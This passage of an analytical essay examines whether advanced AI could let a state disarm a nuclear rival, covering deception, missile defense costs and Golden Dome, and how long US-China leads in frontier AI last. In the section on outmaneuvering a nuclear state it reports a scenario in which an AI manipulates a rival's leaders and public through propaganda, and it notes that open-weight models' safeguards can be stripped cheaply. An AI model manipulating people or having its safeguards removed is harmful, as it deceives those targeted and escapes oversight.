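Geist also thinks AI may help the side that is hiding. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sums up Geist's view of AI as a "fog of war machine" that makes deception more effective instead of making the battlefield transparent. An AI could plan decoys' movements, generate false radio traffic and work out which signals would mislead an enemy's sensors. Russia is already developing an undersea drone called Surrogat, with an advertised range of about 1,400 kilometers, which can imitate a submarine and lay a false trail.

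How well deception protects a nuclear force depends on which side has AGI. If both sides have similar systems, the defender has the easier job, because it needs to create doubt about only a few weapons while the seeker must resolve doubt about all of them. If only the seeker has AGI, the defender must rely on deceptions that people or weaker AI devised. The seeker could practice against millions of simulated deceptions, so many of the real ones might fail. The defender would still benefit from keeping some in reserve, because the seeker's AI cannot learn from deceptions it has never seen used.

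### An attack nobody can rehearse

An attacker would have to know in advance whether its system would work. Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the operation's chance of success, because nobody can rehearse it.

To have a 95 percent chance of total success, a planner would need each attack to fail no more than once in about 2,000 attempts. Establishing that rate with 95 percent confidence would take about 6,200 realistic trials in a row without a failure. No state could run trials like that against another's nuclear forces.

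A state could still test parts of the attack, and the skeptics give this too little weight. It can fire missiles at dummy silos on its own territory. It can also test detection in peacetime by predicting where a launcher will appear, then checking with another satellite or a spy. American submarines did something similar when they trailed Soviet ones for years. An AI that tracked 106 targets and checked each position once a day would make 6,200 checks in about two months.

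Those checks would not be independent, and they would show only how the enemy behaves in peacetime. In a crisis, a navy sends more submarines to sea, and an army scatters its trucks and brings out decoys it has kept in storage. The attacker also cannot check targets it does not know about, because it has no predictions about them to test. Nobody can test some parts of the plan, such as the malware and the timing of a simultaneous attack on everything.

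Complicated operations sometimes work the first time. Apollo 11 landed on the Moon at the first attempt, after NASA had tested the parts and flown most of the mission. But nobody was trying to stop the landing, and failure would have killed three people. Lalwani doubts that a president would risk the country's cities on an AI's report, even if he believed it. A long record of correct predictions on other matters might make leaders more trusting than she expects, but it would be weak evidence that the AI's report on a rival's nuclear forces was correct.

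### A breakthrough the victim cannot see

The skeptics' strongest general argument is that threatened states will respond. But states can respond only to threats they notice, and Winter-Levy himself points out one they might miss. A rival could see sensors being spread across the ocean floor or thousands of new satellites, but not a better way of analyzing data that a state already collects. If an AI suddenly learned to find launchers in existing satellite images, nothing in orbit would change, and the rival would have no reason to build more decoys.

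This is the most favorable case for the proponents. In the earlier inequality, R/m + F < A, the time to build the system (F) is almost zero because the sensors are already in place, and the rival's adaptation time (A) is long because the rival does not know it needs to adapt. The Soviet navy did not know until the Walker ring reported to Moscow. The one improvement that Sanchez found real, AI applied to passive sonar, also needs little building time because new software can run on old hydrophones.

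The available data limits such a breakthrough. Analysis cannot locate a submarine that was beyond the range of every sensor, or a mobile launcher that moved while no satellite was overhead. Hidden gains are therefore most likely where states already watch closely, such as launcher bases, the exits of naval ports and narrow straits, and least likely in the open ocean, where American submarines patrol. A sudden improvement in analysis might expose most of a rival's launchers but not its submarines, which would not be enough for a disarming strike against a country that has both.

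The need for secrecy also limits how a state can use the advantage. It could strike without warning, but it could not be sure that an untested plan would work. To coerce its rival, it would have to show that it knew where the weapons were, and the rival would then move them. Lonergan notes a similar difficulty with military AI in general, because states cannot easily demonstrate capabilities they have strong reasons to conceal. A state could avoid this problem only if its rival could not quickly hide the weapons again.

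The defender can act without proof that a rival has learned to find its forces. It can routinely vary the routes of its launchers, rotate decoys and change submarine patrols at random. These measures do not require advanced AI, but they cost money and wear out crews and vehicles, and a government has to keep them up for years against a danger it cannot confirm.

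## Missile defense, partial success and pressure short of nuclear war

An attacker that destroyed nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons could try to shoot down any missiles the rival still launched, or it could accept the damage. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* treats a disarming strike alone as too uncertain and missile defense against a full arsenal as too expensive. But it finds a combination of the two plausible, because the defenses would only have to intercept a few missiles.

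The arithmetic partly supports this. The earlier attacker, with a 99 percent success rate against each target, had only a one-in-three chance of destroying all 106. If its defenses then stop everything fired by nine out of ten survivors, the chance that nothing lands rises to 90 percent. But some survivors can fire far more than others. According to *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (Lamb and Grego, 2026), a Russian submarine has 16 missiles carrying about 100 warheads in total. A defense would need a 99.9 percent chance of intercepting each warhead to have a 90 percent chance of stopping all 100.

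### Boost, midcourse and terminal defense

A missile from North Korea would take about 40 minutes to cover the 11,000 kilometers to Boston. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study of whether the United States could stop such a missile, divides the flight into three phases.

The boost phase is the three to five minutes when the missile's engines are burning. The exhaust is bright and the missile has not yet released its warheads and decoys, so the defender has a single target that is easy to see. But an interceptor must be close enough to reach it in that time. Aircraft might get that close to North Korea. They would have much more trouble reaching a missile field deep inside Russia or China, so a defense against those countries would need interceptors in orbit.

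The midcourse phase begins when the engines stop and lasts 20 to 30 minutes. The only system that now defends the continental United States against intercontinental missiles intercepts them in this phase, using interceptors based in Alaska and California. The defender has more time, but there is no air in space to slow anything down, so a light decoy balloon travels alongside a heavy warhead and sensors have to tell them apart.

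In the terminal phase, the warhead falls through the last 100 kilometers in less than a minute. Air slows light decoys more than warheads, so the defender can tell them apart. But the interceptor has so little time that it must be based near the place it protects, and a large country would need batteries around every city.

Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that AI could help missile defense by predicting missiles' paths, combining data from several sensors to pick out the warheads, and designing lighter interceptors. However, a program learns to recognize decoys from examples, and rivals hide theirs. They could also stage misleading missile tests so that the AI learned the wrong signs. A much more capable AI might need fewer examples if it could work out from physics how a balloon decoy must cool or tumble differently from a warhead. Rivals would then have to build decoys that cooled and tumbled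 like warheads, which would make the decoys more expensive.

Launching many missiles at once also favors the side that launches them. That side can choose the time and direction and can attack the radars and satellites that guide the interceptors, while the defender has to be ready everywhere.

Lamb and Grego write that the United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defense over seven decades, and that no system has yet been shown to be capable of intercepting even one missile under the conditions of a nuclear attack. The American Physical Society study, which they helped lead, forecasts that defenses against North Korea will remain weak for the next 15 years. This forecast, like those about submarines, would be less reliable if AI greatly sped up research.

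### The cost-exchange ratio

Whether the leading state can afford a shield depends on the cost-exchange ratio. In Pimpale's example, the rival adds a missile for $1 million and the leading state needs a $10 million interceptor to stop it. At that 10 to 1 ratio, the rival can cheaply outbuild the shield. If AI lowered the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the ratio would be 1 to 10, and each missile the rival added would cost it ten times what the leading state would spend to stop it.

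The example assumes that one interceptor stops one missile. If each interceptor instead hits half the time, and misses are independent, the leading state has to fire ten at each missile to stop it 99.9 percent of the time. Ten interceptors at $100,000 each cost as much as the missile. If the missile also releases one cheap decoy that looks like a warhead, the leading state has to fire at both and pays twice what its rival does.

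Better interceptors would help a good deal. If each hit nine times in ten, three shots would be enough, and the rival would need at least three decoys per missile to regain its advantage. But misses are unlikely to be fully independent, because if one interceptor misclassifies a warhead as a decoy, the next will probably do the same.

A rich state can also afford an unfavorable cost ratio. If it has four times as much to spend on the contest as its rival, it can spend up to $4 to offset each dollar the rival spends. Binder's fourfold lead in output after a two-year head start would therefore make up for a ratio of 4 to 1 if both countries spent the same share of their output.

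### Golden Dome

In January 2025, President Trump ordered a defense against missile attacks by any adversary, including Russia and China. The program, Golden Dome, is starting with smaller aims. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the program's director, General Michael Guetlein, said in September that the first stage would combine existing systems by 2028. It would defend against a surprise attack on the country's leaders or an attack by a rogue state. A second stage, by 2035, would rely on directed energy and other new technology. Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years.

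Protecting leaders from a surprise attack helps a country retaliate but leaves most of its cities as exposed as before. The first stage would therefore strengthen American deterrence more than it would reduce other countries' ability to deter the United States.

The most ambitious part of the program is a fleet of interceptors in orbit. FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) describes it as more or less a revival of Brilliant Pebbles, a concept from President Reagan's missile defense program. Twelve contractors had passed ground tests by August 2026, and flight tests will begin in 2027. But the Senate majority leader indicated in September that Congress was unlikely to provide the additional $18 billion Trump had requested for 2027.

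The Pentagon has not published a detailed missile defense design, so the Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates the cost of the office's own design, at about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Around 60 percent of that would pay for 7,800 interceptors in orbit, enough to engage ten intercontinental missiles launched at nearly the same time.

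TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes the office's explanation of why the system would need so many interceptors. An interceptor can reach a rising missile in time only from a low orbit, and a satellite in low orbit cannot stay above one place. Keeping 20 interceptors within range of a launch site, enough to fire two at each of ten missiles, therefore requires thousands more in orbit elsewhere. Atmospheric drag also brings each satellite down after about five years, so keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years takes roughly 30,000.

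The number depends heavily on how fast the interceptors fly and how soon they can launch. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* cites two other estimates.

| Estimate | Missiles to stop | Interceptors in orbit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office, earlier estimate | One or two North Korean, liquid fuel | 1,000 to 2,000 | $161 billion to $542 billion over 20 years |
| Congressional Budget Office, 2026 | Ten | 7,800 | $743 billion over 20 years |
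| American Physical Society | Ten North Korean, solid fuel | 40,000 | About $1 trillion to build and launch |

The two estimates for ten missiles differ fivefold, probably in part because solid-fuel rockets burn out sooner and leave interceptors less time.

Estimates for a complete system vary even more. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute has projected costs from $250 billion to $2.4 trillion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. The Association of Air Force Missileers quotes him as putting the most robust shield at $3.6 trillion. Winter-Levy's figure of about $3.5 trillion for a system that might stop only North Korea's missiles is therefore relatively high. Guetlein objects that outside analysts do not understand the program's design, but the Pentagon has refused the budget office's requests for briefings.

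The Congressional Budget Office expects a full-scale Russian or Chinese attack to overwhelm the system it priced, and Lamb and Grego see no prospect of stopping such an attack in the foreseeable future. A state that had struck first would face a much smaller attack, but even that could overwhelm the defense. One surviving Russian submarine could fire 16 missiles. If the interceptors in orbit stopped ten, the other six would release about 38 warheads. The budget office's design also has 372 long-range ground-based interceptors at seven sites, nearly ten for each warhead if all of them were within reach. But if each warhead traveled with ten convincing decoys, there would be more than 400 objects, which would outnumber the ground-based interceptors.

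Cheaper hardware would help the defender less than Pimpale's example suggests. If the fleet has to grow in proportion to the salvo, each additional missile launched from the same area at the same time requires another 780 satellites. Those satellites would cost about $17 billion at the budget office's price of $22 million each. Even at $100,000 each, they would cost $78 million, compared with $1 million for the missile in the example.

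The ratio would be better if the surviving missiles were scattered around the world, because more of the interceptors would then be within range of a missile. Lasers in orbit might improve it further, since one laser could hit several missiles in turn. Pimpale imagines tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. At the budget office's ratio, 50,000 could engage about 64 missiles at once, as many as four Russian submarines carry. A defense of that size would be valuable after a nearly perfect first strike, but of little use against an intact arsenal.

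### Bombs that do not arrive by missile

Even a perfect missile shield would not keep out every nuclear weapon. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon points out that a state worried about such a shield could turn to undersea drones or hide weapons in advance. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo. Fearon thinks American missile defenses, and the American withdrawal from a treaty limiting them, contributed to Russia's decision to build it. The American Physical Society observes that a missile defense affects the arms race at once but gives decisive protection only when it is nearly perfect.

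These alternatives have drawbacks. The state has to prepare them before the attack, it may lose close control of weapons it keeps far from home, and their discovery could start the war they were supposed to deter. An AI that was good at searching ports and coastal waters would also find some of the weapons. But the attacker would have to be confident it had found them all, and Fearon doubts that it could be, leaving aside the possibility of mind control.

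Goldstein and Salib mention a more desperate option, in which a weak state threatens to detonate a large nuclear stockpile on its own soil and cause a nuclear winter, which no missile defense could prevent. Few would believe such a threat in an ordinary dispute, because carrying it out would destroy the state that made it. The threat would be more believable from a government that expected to be destroyed anyway.

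### Two cities or twenty

If some warheads are likely to get through, the attacker's leaders have to decide how many they could accept. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that nuclear strategists have long disagreed about this.

Most academic theorists think that a few surviving warheads deter about as well as hundreds do, a view called assured retaliation. They would see little point in a strike that destroyed 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons, since the remaining tenth would still devastate the United States. They also think it dangerous to prepare for such a strike. The other school favors damage limitation, which aims to reduce, but not eliminate, the harm a rival's nuclear forces could do. This has long been American policy, and some academics support it. Its defenders think losing two cities is very different from losing 20. They add that a rival who believes the United States can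 limit the damage will take American threats more seriously.

Under the second view, proponents have much less to prove. Suppose a rival has 300 warheads, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of surviving the strike and getting past the defenses. On average, three would land. The chance that none would land is only 5 percent, but the chance that no more than five would is 92 percent. For a 92 percent chance that none would land, each warhead's chance of getting through could be no higher than about 1 in 3,500. A leader who would accept up to five warheads can therefore tolerate a failure rate about 35 times higher than one who would accept none.

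Five warheads would still be a catastrophe. The American Physical Society estimates that a single one over a major American city could kill a million people. Warheads also tend to survive in groups. If one submarine escapes, so do about a hundred warheads, and being willing to lose five cities does not help. Settling for damage limitation therefore reduces what an attacker must achieve much more against a country that relies on missiles in silos and on trucks than against one with several submarines at sea.

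AI could improve estimates of how many warheads would land, but it could not determine how many would be unacceptable. As Winter-Levy says, that is a political question, and the answer depends on the stakes and on who is in charge. Two people could therefore agree on every technical forecast and still disagree about whether a state has a decisive advantage.

AI may, however, change what losses leaders will accept. In the discussion below *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, its author suggests that once machines run the economy, leaders who are personally safe might be readier to put their civilians at risk. The author also expects an authoritarian government to strike with a smaller lead than a democracy would need, because it would have fewer qualms about the losses. A rival that deters by threatening cities would then have less bargaining power.

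### Contests of resolve

Damage limitation also matters if nobody launches a first strike. In a simple version of Fearon's auction, the highest risk of nuclear war a state will accept over an issue equals the value it places on the issue divided by the harm it expects from the war.

Suppose a nuclear war would do 100 units of harm to each side. The rival values its own survival at 100 and a disputed territory at 20, while the leading state values winning a contest over either at 5.

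| Issue | Highest risk the rival will run | Highest risk the leading state will run | The same, if defenses cut its expected harm to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival's survival | 100% | 5% | 50% |
| The disputed territory | 20% | 5% | 50% |

Before it can limit the damage from an attack, the leading state loses both the contest over territory and the one over the rival's survival. Once it can, it wins the territory but still loses when the rival's survival is at stake. It could match the rival's resolve on survival only if defenses cut its expected harm to a twentieth of the original level. The numbers are invented, but they show how partial missile defense could gain a state a good deal without letting it dictate terms on everything.

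Goldstein and Salib expect a similar division even if nuclear forces remain as secure as they are now. A state with AGI might win one proxy war after another without facing a believable nuclear threat. If the United States lost the race to AGI, it could no longer police the world but could still defend its own territory. They doubt, for example, that it could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

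Fearon is less sure that conventional superiority would let a state take much territory once more than one state has AGI. Attackers have to cross open country, where better surveillance and targeting make them easier to hit, so he guesses that defense would benefit more. The advantage could be larger while only one side had AGI. He accepts that a state that could remove every flaw in its own networks and disable its enemy's communications could fight far more effectively, at least for a time.

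### Outgrowing and outmaneuvering a nuclear state

Some proponents think a leading state could eventually get its way on vital matters too, without a nuclear showdown. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes how such a state might make a series of demands, each too small to justify nuclear war. Meanwhile, it would build overwhelming conventional forces, carry out deniable attacks on its rival's industry and research, and use propaganda to persuade the rival's elite that resistance was hopeless. In the essay's example, the United States might convince Chinese leaders that a war over Taiwan would end in an embarrassing defeat.

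Many small demands can add up to a large risk. If each carries an independent 2 percent chance of provoking a nuclear response, 20 demands carry a 33 percent chance and 50 carry a 64 percent chance. The essay acknowledges that nobody can say when a demand becomes worth a nuclear war, because leaders also react to domestic politics and wounded pride. It responds that the AI would have to predict or manipulate their decisions. The risk from each demand might fall as the rival grew weaker, but the rival might also recognize the pattern and resist while it was still strong.

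Persuasion would make this strategy much easier. According to the essay, advanced AI would probably be very effective at persuading an ordinary person who has no help, but leaders with their own AI advisers would probably be harder to manipulate. Fearon considers it fanciful that AGI could make huge majorities believe whatever its owner wanted, and expects propaganda to produce more distrust and division. A divided rival might be easier to coerce, but its response would be harder to predict.

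A state could also outgrow its rival economically, though this would take longer. The essay cites the Soviet Union, which could not sustain an arms race with the United States and eventually collapsed. It suggests the same could happen to Russia if the United States and China filled their territory with self-replicating factories and Russia had no advanced AI. However, the Soviet collapse took decades, and Russia kept a nuclear arsenal that could destroy American cities and did not become an American dependency. Winter-Levy notes that the American economy is now about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet Washington still has limited influence over Moscow on issues that Russian leaders care about enough.

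North Korea is a harder case for the proponents. Winter-Levy says the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times its economic output but little ability to coerce it. He describes the record of sanctions, information campaigns and cyberattacks against nuclear states as extremely mixed at best.

The essay nevertheless predicts that small nuclear states will become vassals as their economies fall behind, and mentions China's control over North Korea's coal and food imports. But North Korea has been far behind for decades and has kept building weapons, so relative poverty evidently does not make a nuclear state obey. North Korea's record is weaker evidence about what AI could add, because no rival has yet been able to disrupt the country's whole economy at will or influence its officials one by one. Winter-Levy accepts that new technologies might provide a way around nuclear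 weapons.

The essay argues that the strategy would work better against some countries than others. In its assessment, the United States probably could not undermine China's deterrent, because China has its own AI industry and could use any delay to protect its forces. The essay describes Russia as more vulnerable and the small nuclear powers as more vulnerable still. But a country without advanced AI might get it from an ally. The essay acknowledges that China could supply Russia with computing power and models, and China would have good reason to do so if Russia's collapse would leave it facing the United States alone.

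### Would leaders use the advantage?

A disarming strike would require leaders to launch hundreds or perhaps thousands of nuclear weapons based on a plan that nobody could test. Winter-Levy expects leaders to fear nuclear war more than losing the race to AGI, because they know what a nuclear war would look like but can only guess what it would be like to live in a world where a rival had won.

Norms may also restrain leaders. Winter-Levy recalls that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons, partly because its leaders did not want to be the aggressors and thought the public would not tolerate an unprovoked nuclear strike. Fearon also considers a premeditated strike unlikely and worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike. But norms restrain some leaders more than others, and the proponents' argument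 requires only one leader who would act.

Military success might still not produce obedience. Winter-Levy points out that the United States lost the wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite unquestioned technological superiority and many years of trying to impose its political preferences. Neither enemy had nuclear weapons, so a state that had neutralized its rival's arsenal could still face the same problem. A proponent could answer that casualties helped turn the American public against both wars, and that robots would spare the occupier's soldiers. That might let an occupation last longer, but it would not make people accept the government it installed.

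A leading state might only want its rival to close its data centers or give up its warheads. That might not require an occupation, because a government can order these steps and inspectors can check them. Both are much smaller tasks than building a new state in Afghanistan, though giving up warheads is the sort of demand a nuclear power would resist most strongly.

Pimpale argues that a state able to carry out a successful first strike would have enormous leverage even if it never used its weapons, because it could credibly threaten to win almost any war. The threat could work even if the rival was not certain it was real. A rival that saw a 20 percent chance that refusing would lead to a successful strike would do better to concede anything it valued at less than a fifth of its survival. It would not know whether the leading state's planners considered a strike with such poor odds unthinkable.

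Missile defenses suit this kind of pressure better than a secret method of finding submarines, because the leading state can display them without making them useless. The rival can respond by threatening to launch at the first sign of an attack, and the leading state would have to decide whether the rival was bluffing.

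## How long a lead in frontier AI lasts

Most of the advantages that proponents expect would last only while the rival lacks comparable AI. Pimpale's tenfold cut in the cost of weapons assumes that the rival's costs stay the same, and an AI that finds hidden launchers is less useful once the rival's AI can design decoys. The frontier lead is the gap, in months or in capability, between one state's best AI and its nearest rival's. Most 2026 estimates given in months put China four to nine months behind the United States. Proponents and skeptics disagree about whether a lead of that size could ever be decisive.

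### Months, points and computing power

An evaluator can measure a lead in months by giving many models the same tests and finding when the leader first reached the score of the follower's best model. The evaluator can also measure the lead in capability by comparing both sides' best models on the same day. The two measures rise and fall together only while progress is steady.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale. Its best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. When progress is faster, a lag of a given number of months amounts to a larger gap in points, and a given gap in points amounts to fewer months. The table shows both conversions at these two rates and at a hypothetical 28 points a year.

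| Leader's pace, in points a year | A seven-month lag, in points | An eight-point gap, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.5 | 16 |
| 14 | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| 28 | 16.3 | 3.4 |

If the pace of AI progress doubles, a follower that stays seven months behind ends up twice as far behind in capability. To keep the capability gap the same, it would have to halve its lag to three and a half months. So a rival can seem to be catching up when its lag is measured in months, even though the gap in capability hasn't changed.

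Something like this may have happened in 2026. Epoch AI reported in May that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. These averages imply that the closed models were improving by about 24 points a year. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would have been a lag of almost seven months.

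Computing power is a third measure, and it better indicates what a country could do next than what it has done. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used nearly 90 times as much computing to train Grok 3, released in February 2025, as DeepSeek used for R1, released a month earlier. The two models' index scores were almost the same, at about 139. R1 was a reasoning model, so a better method made up for much less computing. But these figures cover only the training of single models, not the chips a company uses for experiments and for running AI systems as researchers. Those chips would matter more if AI did most of the research.

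### The gap between the United States and China

By Epoch's count, American companies have built every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The data end in December 2025, and the gap in scores grew over the final six months. Leading models that Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek released in that period all scored about 145, while the top American score rose from 147, for xAI's Grok 4, to 154, for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

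The U.S. government runs its own tests at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier, level with OpenAI's GPT-5. The method comes from school testing. Each model gets an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and the chance of a right answer is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

CAISI estimated each model's ability from the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests, using a scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If DeepSeek V4 had a 50 percent chance of answering a question correctly, GPT-5.5 would have a chance of about 93 percent.

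DeepSeek's own test results implied a lag of only about two months. The choice of tests explains much of the difference, because developers can tune a model to published tests, even unintentionally, but not to tests they have never seen. On a public test of graduate-level science, DeepSeek V4 scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On an unpublished test of moving software from one programming language to another, they scored 44 and 78, and on a set of difficult hacking challenges they scored 32 and 71.

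Percentages, which headlines often use, have the same weakness. Business Today (2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index as saying that the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model 2.7 percent ahead in March. According to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence measured 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, after 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, gave about 3 percent in October. These figures come from different collections of tests, so they do not form a trend. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), a study from an AI safety research program, found gaps from 1.4 to 6.8 percent depending on the metric. It also found that developers' own scores run about five percentage points too high, and that this excess does not differ significantly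 between the two countries.

A model can match its rivals at one skill and trail far behind at another. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages and other visible parts of software, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that K3 was far behind at cyberattacks. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. The testers also had the models try to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so 20 times on average.

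Hacking is closer to military use than web design is, and the lag in months has been shrinking there. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, quotes the British institute's finding that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind at cyber tasks, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In a November report with the select committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites an American developer's finding that a new model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees want tougher rules on Chinese AI and have reason to stress the danger, but their five-month figure falls within the British institute's range.

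At the end of that month, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. Both reports can be right, because the earlier one concerns a single skill and Ahmed's is an overall forecast. A faster American pace could also widen the gap after Zhipu's release.

### Company leads and unreleased models

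Leads between companies can disappear much faster. On March 31, 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 on Epoch AI's index, beating the record of 142.7 set by OpenAI's o1. OpenAI's o3 retook the record 16 days later with 147.1. At 14 points a year, the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 equals about two months of progress.

Epoch AI dates o3's first publication to December 2024, more than three months before Gemini 2.5 Pro took the record, so OpenAI did not build o3 in those 16 days, and the two companies were probably close all along. A change of leader between two American companies also doesn't shorten the American lead over China. It shows how quickly a competitor with similar money, chips and staff can match the best model, but a Chinese company has fewer of the best chips.

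Public scores depend on when companies choose to release models. The real lead is

public lead + leader's delay − follower's delay,

where each delay is the time a developer keeps a model to itself. If the public gap is seven months, the leader waits three months before release and the follower waits one, the real gap is nine months.

Leading AI developers sometimes hold models back. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a version of its stronger Mythos class made safe for general use. It did not release Mythos 5 to the public, so outsiders could not evaluate it, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Fable 5 was also hard to score. Its safeguards passed about 8 percent of the tasks in one index to an older model, and some evaluators counted such cases as failures while others did not.

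The follower could also fall further behind. The House committees mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. With such restrictions, public scores would make China look weaker than it was. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, so two governments may reach different conclusions about who is ahead. One might then risk a confrontation it would have avoided with better information.

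### What wears a lead down

Published research helps every follower catch up. The 44-fold gain in training efficiency that Patel and Han measured came entirely from published methods and data, which a Chinese company could use as freely as an American one. Knowing that something works can also be enough for a follower to reproduce it. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024 without disclosing how it had trained them. A little over four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which scored higher on Epoch's index than OpenAI's o1-mini.

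Researchers also spread knowledge when they change jobs, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that talent still flows between leading companies and between countries. A departing researcher cannot take a model along but will remember which expensive experiments failed. It is hard to say how many months this saves the new employer. The flow would probably slow if governments came to see AI research as military work.

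A rival could close the gap at once by stealing the leading model. A trained model is a file of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the top level would stop a determined attack by a well-equipped state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and no quick fix would get them to level four or five within months. The thief would still need enough chips to run the model and enough skill to improve it, though the stolen AI could supply some of that skill.

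A single theft also closes the gap only temporarily. Suppose a follower steals the leader's best model but has so much less computing power that it improves the model half as fast. After a year, the follower would be six months behind, and it would have to keep stealing newer models to stay level.

A cheaper method is distillation, which means training a model on a rival's answers. The House committees report that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect the outputs of American models, and they attribute much of China's apparent progress to this. That claim is hard to check from outside, because a company that distilled a rival's model may also have done good research of its own. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse at cyberattacks than at other work. American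 models refuse many requests for attack code, so a company copying their answers would get few good examples to train on.

Distillation requires access to the model, so rivals can't distill one that the leader keeps to itself. Open-weight releases don't spread those models either, but they do spread AI to countries that could build nothing comparable. Going by Epoch's average, any state with enough chips could run a model about as good as the best closed model of four months earlier. It could also remove the developer's safeguards, which the House committees say would cost a few thousand dollars for Zhipu's model.

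A follower can also make the same discovery independently. This takes longer than copying, but security at the leading company can't prevent it.

### What could prolong a lead

More computing power lets a company run more experiments, train larger models and, once AI does the research, run more AI researchers. If two countries had identical models but one could run five times as many copies, that country would have an advantage. American export controls on advanced chips are meant to secure this kind of advantage. R1 shows that better methods can make up for a shortage of computing power, at least for a time, and Bloomberg Intelligence describes Chinese companies as generally taking a leaner approach. But the leader can usually adopt those methods too and run them on more chips. Ahmed names export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the reasons Chinese models may fall further behind.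 Chinese models have remained several months behind through years of controls, but this does not show how large the lag would have been without them.

If a company stops publishing, keeps its best model in-house and limits who can see the code, rivals have less to read, copy or steal. Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment had the same purpose. The Mythos Preview case suggests that secrecy has limits, because Zhipu reached similar ability at one task within about five months even though that model was kept from the public. Secrecy also means that companies within the leading country learn less from one another.

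Proponents expect a small lead to grow mainly because of automated research. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes the view that once AI does most of the work of improving AI, even a small lead can only widen, making it impossible to close. It quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on turning a temporary lead into a durable advantage. Anthropic went further in a pitch deck, predicting that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. In the spring of 2025, neither OpenAI nor Google was pulling away, and the record on Epoch's index was still passing from OpenAI to Google and back within weeks. This does not refute the forecast, which is about later cycles.

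In the earlier feedback model, having AI do the research widens the gap only if r is above 1. If r were 2 and the first doubling took six months, a follower six months behind would start one doubling back. When the leader had completed ten doublings, the follower would be almost seven back, with software about a hundredth as capable. The follower would stay one doubling behind if r were 1, and would slowly catch up if r were below 1.

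A leader could use sabotage to delay its rival's project, and a follower that feared domination could attack the leader's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that a successful attack on a data center would stop development there almost at once, and that no country can now reliably prevent one. But they cite research showing that even states at war have seldom done severe, targeted damage by cyberattack. Missiles would be more reliable than cyberattacks but far more likely to start a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect sabotage to slow progress but not stop it permanently, because researchers would keep what they had learned even if their data center were destroyed.

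### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Cryptography provides the clearest recent case of two companies reaching a militarily useful result at about the same time. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models in recent months, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They promptly told the U.S. government, consulted it about what to make public, and are withholding their methods. The flaws do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public.

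The discoveries suggest that neither company could have counted on keeping such a result to itself for long. Each had a rival with a similarly capable model, and the rival needed no leak or theft to find weaknesses too. But the companies have not published the exact dates, so the discoveries may have come days or several months apart. The companies also have not said that they found the same weaknesses. And they are not very independent, since both are American, draw on the same research literature and hire from the same pool of people.

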